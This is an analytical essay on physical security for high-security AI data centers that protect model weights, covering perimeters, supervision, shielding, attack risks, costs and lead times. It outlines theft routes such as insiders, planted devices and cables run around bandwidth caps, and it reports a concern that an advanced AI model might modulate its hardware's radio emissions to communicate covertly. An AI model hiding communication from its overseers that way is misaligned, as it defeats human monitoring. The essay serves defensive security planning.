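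The developer's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify that a Red Zone meets the rules. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance, and RAND does not require government accreditation either. But a security officer whose employer needs the site open next month is under pressure to approve it. Hiring an outside team to try to break in would be a cheap way to check the site's security.

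### In what sense is physical security the foundation?

Thiergart and colleagues write, without arguing for it at length, that physical security "forms the foundation for all other SL5 protections". But they identify the hardware cap on data leaving the weight enclave, rather than the walls, as the measure that still limits theft if other measures fail. Their claim about foundations therefore does not necessarily mean that physical security deserves the most money.

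The two claims are compatible because the cap is a physical device that limits only the traffic passing through it. It still works if hackers control every computer in the enclave, but not if an intruder runs a cable around it, replaces it or steals a drive. An air gap has the same weakness, since anyone who can plug in a transmitter can bridge it. Physical security is the foundation in the sense that the other protections assume nobody has tampered with the hardware. It is therefore necessary, but more of it may still add little protection.

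The cap also depends on the weights being much larger than the data the enclave legitimately needs to send out. Thiergart and colleagues assume this, and they say that a developer will need other controls if it stops being true. If frontier models became much smaller, for example, a cap loose enough for normal work would let the weights out too quickly. Searches and supervision would still make it harder to carry a drive out, but they would not stop a theft over the network.

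### Matching measures to routes

| Measure | What it hinders | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous walls, interlocking doors, alarms | An outsider slipping in | Anyone with a valid badge |
| Two people present at all times | An employee or technician acting alone | Two people working together, or a partner who doesn't understand the task |
| Device bans, sealed ports, exit searches | Carrying out a copy, or plugging in a device | Equipment altered before delivery |
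| Regular inspection | Devices planted earlier | Implants that look like normal parts |
| Shielded rooms and racks | Listening from outside, and implants that use radio | Data sent by cable or carried out |
| Hardened conduit with alarms | Tapping the cables between buildings | Attacks on the machines at either end |
| Soundproofing | Overhearing conversations | Nearly every way of stealing weights |
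| Vehicle barriers, armed response, drone defenses | Bombing or an armed raid | Covert theft |

One of RAND's examples shows why the rows on supervision and inspection matter. Attackers posing as overnight janitors got into the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank and installed keyloggers, which record what people type. The bank's doors presumably worked, but cleaners were allowed in. An escort could have stopped the attackers, and a regular inspection could have found the devices.

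None of these measures directly stops a hacker abroad, but a hacker can undermine several of them. RAND points out that locks, cameras and alarms depend on computers. A developer that buys an elaborate entry system therefore has another network to defend. Researchers have forged hotel master keys, and activists who broke into the security company Verkada gained access to live feeds from well over 100,000 cameras.

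Thiergart and colleagues would apply only some of the ICD 705 rules to a given site, depending on whether the developer is mainly worried about theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage, AI systems acting on their own and theft of research ideas. They do not list which rules each choice would leave out, but soundproofing looks like an obvious candidate. It makes sense in an office where researchers discuss how to train the next model, but is hard to justify in a server hall, where most of the noise comes from fans rather than conversation.

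Shielding is harder to judge, because public evidence suggests that stray signals could leak a key but not a whole model. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced AI model might control its hardware's radio emissions to communicate secretly. They have not settled whether shielded racks need to meet the full government specification or a weaker one. For now, shielding whole halls against theft is mostly a precaution against secret methods of attack, and shielding only the few racks that handle keys would be much cheaper.

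### Protection against attack

In March 2026, during Iran's strikes on Gulf states, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power disruption, and water damage from fire suppression. No one appears to have reported stolen data, and destroying a server probably wouldn't help anyone copy its data.

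The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) links the growing risk of physical attack to the reliance of federal agencies and infrastructure operators on AI for everyday decisions. This reliance gives an enemy a reason to disable a data center, but not to copy a model. Harris and Harris also studied sabotage and, according to Perrigo's account of their report, described an attack that could cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. They withheld the details of the attack.

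Defending against such attacks takes different measures. A wide gap between the fence and the building reduces the damage from a vehicle bomb, and barriers keep trucks from getting close. A site also needs spare transformers and cooling equipment. Drone defense is especially hard for private companies, because US law generally bars them from jamming drones or shooting them down. They can watch for drones and harden the roof, but they need the government's help to do more.

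Drones can also help spies. In 2022 a security researcher described how a US financial firm had found two drones on its roof carrying equipment to attack its Wi-Fi. But such a drone has little to attack in a data hall without wireless devices, and removing Wi-Fi costs far less than defending the airspace.

Armed guards protect against theft as well as attack, since a raid could be an attempt to steal the weights. RAND cites a robbery at a Chicago data center, the fourth break-in there in two years, in which the attackers overpowered a guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment. A similar raid on an AI developer would be less rewarding, because unplugged servers and encrypted drives would not give the raiders readable weights. They would have to stay long enough to force staff to unlock the data.

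RAND also notes that an armed break-in costs much more than a covert one and is easier to trace to the state behind it. A military takeover would probably provoke serious retaliation. These deterrents are weaker when a government seizes a site on its own territory. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers entered data centers across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted. A developer that keeps weights in another country has to consider whether that country's government might do the same. Private security would not stop an army, so it is safer to keep the most valuable weights somewhere else.

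A developer may have good reasons to spend money guarding against sabotage, since losing a campus could set it back by a year. But it shouldn't count that spending as protection against theft.

### Does a heavier perimeter add much?

One argument against spending more on perimeter security is that a basic perimeter already keeps out most unauthorized outsiders. Suppose each checkpoint independently stops 90% of them (an invented figure). Two checkpoints, which RAND already asks for at SL3, would let 1% through. A third would cut that to 0.1%, an improvement of less than one percentage point. It would not stop a recruited technician whose badge opens all three doors or, if the doors share one control system, a hacker who can unlock them all at once.

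Money may not be the main constraint. The Security Industry Association's *RISE Resource 30* (2026) refers to the "significant price tag" of complying with ICD 705, and reports that most companies spent most of 2025 working out which of their secure areas were critical. There seems to be no public estimate of what it would cost to harden an AI campus. The 2,800 racks on a campus with 200,000 accelerators would cost about $8.4 billion, at a reported price of around $3 million per rack. If hardening the campus cost $500 million (an invented figure), it would add only about 6% to the cost of the racks.

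Construction delays also waste about $140 million for each month the racks sit idle, assuming a useful life of five years. Heavy construction takes up the attention of a security team that could be finding forgotten copies of the weights.

One breach of the data hall can defeat many other protections, including the air gap, the bandwidth cap and, if the intruder has help from someone who controls the server's software, the processors' memory encryption. Walls also make other physical measures more effective. Searching people at one door does little good if they can leave by another, and a weekly inspection is worth less if strangers can enter the next day.

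This is a good argument for a complete perimeter, but it gives much less support to a heavily built one. To support searches and inspections, the enclosure needs few doors, no gaps and alarms that somebody answers, but it does not need to stop a truck. The Red Zone rules are mostly of this kind, and they are worth following around the rooms where machines can read the weights. Beyond that, a developer worried about theft would probably get more from spending on supervision.

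Supervision on that scale takes many people, but it costs less than heavy construction. Suppose a detailed inspection takes half an hour per rack. Checking 2,800 racks every week would take 1,400 hours, or 35 full-time inspectors, and 70 if they worked in pairs. At $200,000 a year each, 70 inspectors would cost $14 million a year, so the hypothetical $500 million would pay for about 35 years of inspections. It would be harder to find 70 people who understand the hardware and can be trusted around it, because each of them would be another potential insider threat.

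Reducing the area that needs protection would lower all of these costs. A small isolated site that only runs a finished model might need a few shielded racks. Training spreads the weights across far more accelerators, so most of a training campus might have to meet the strictest rules. The cost of physical protection therefore depends heavily on how the developer arranges its computing, which is partly an engineering decision.

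### What has to start early?

A protection can also be the binding constraint because of how long it takes to put in place. A developer that decides in 2028 that it needs SL5 will have to wait for whichever necessary part takes longest, however much it is willing to spend. The SL5 task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of choosing to do so, so Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on measures that need years of preparation, which can't be added in that time.

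Thiergart and colleagues say that accelerator security features take years to develop. The other times in this table are rough estimates.

| Measure | Time needed | Can a developer add it to an existing site? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rules, device bans, searches | Weeks to months | Yes |
| Shielded racks | Months | Usually, if power and cooling allow |
| Continuous walls, room shielding, hardened conduit | A year or more | With difficulty |
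| Vetting the most trusted staff | Months per person, longer to set up the program | Yes |
| New accelerator security features | Several years | Only by replacing the accelerators |

Harris and Harris give the strongest warning about buildings, writing in April 2025 that security "can't be bolted on later" and that a national project would need a new data center with security designed in from the start. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that the country could end up with dozens of data centers stranded because nobody can retrofit them to the required level of security.

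Some experience supports the warning. The bugged US embassy building in Moscow opened 21 years after construction began. Developers also often build in a hurry. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI took 122 days to set up a cluster of 100,000 accelerators in a former Memphis factory, which was probably not designed to meet ICD 705.

But "stranded" may be too strong. A site that can't protect the best model can still run older ones, and a developer can move finished weights to a secure building on an encrypted drive. Much depends on whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, which Thiergart and colleagues leave open. If shielded, locked racks are enough, many existing sites could be adapted. If each enclave needs a separate building, the warning fully applies to the large campuses where developers train models, because they can't move that much equipment to a small secure site.

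Accelerators probably take longer to fix than buildings, but developers replace them every few years, so a feature left out of one generation can go into the next. A building may last for decades, so a developer constructing a campus now would be wise to pay for the parts that are hardest to add later, such as space for separate rooms and for shielding, and add the rest when needed.

Vetting also takes time. US Top Secret clearances have recently taken most of a year, and a private program would first have to hire investigators and deal with privacy laws that differ between states. A company could therefore finish building a Red Zone before anyone is cleared to enter it unescorted.

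Smaller sites could be ready sooner. RAND considers the technology proven for SL5 facilities that only run trained models, and recommends starting detailed design and prototyping now. These facilities may be delayed mostly because nobody has ordered one.

### Where physical measures rank

The US government has not finished writing the technical standards it wants for high-security AI data centers. The draft NIST published in July 2026 covers only the computing environment and leaves the building and its perimeter to a related project, so it does not rank physical measures against digital ones. The draft describes threats to firmware as among the most significant that AI data centers face, and mentions that some high-security sites could limit the speed of their gateways.

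The related project seems to be under way. The agenda NIST (2026) published for a workshop that month lists a session on construction and physical security, where Luis Cosio of the SL5 task force was due to present AI705, an adaptation of ICD 705 for AI data centers. The agenda also lists a talk on an SL3 standard from RAND in another session.

The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of sites that train frontier models. The last of the six gaps it lists is physical security and stray signals, though it doesn't say the order reflects importance. It considers this gap more relevant when the attacker is a sophisticated state, and notes that ordinary data center standards rarely cover stray signals. Its near-term recommendations, none of which is about guards or walls, include protecting checkpoints (copies of a model that developers save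 during training) and isolating the networks that operators use to manage servers.

RAND's 2024 report also left stronger perimeters out of its eight urgent priorities. Experts therefore seem to agree that most developers have more pressing work to do first, even though a site built to resist states needs serious physical protection. A developer that has finished the urgent work can't use either list to justify neglecting physical security.

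Developers' public commitments focus on the earlier work. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, a set of stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, aimed mainly at non-state attackers. It highlighted two-person authorization for access to weights and early limits on outgoing bandwidth. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended security at about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. No frontier developer appears to have publicly committed to SCIF-style data halls.

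Some of them are at least preparing for the possibility. Thiergart and colleagues thank security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing to the draft SL5 standard, but note that the contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. In a separate study of whether the US government should promote stronger security at AI companies, RAND warns that competitive pressure may make voluntary commitments unreliable, and that overly strict requirements could limit innovation. Competitive pressure also affects construction, because a developer that delays a campus to install shielding gives its rivals a head start on training.
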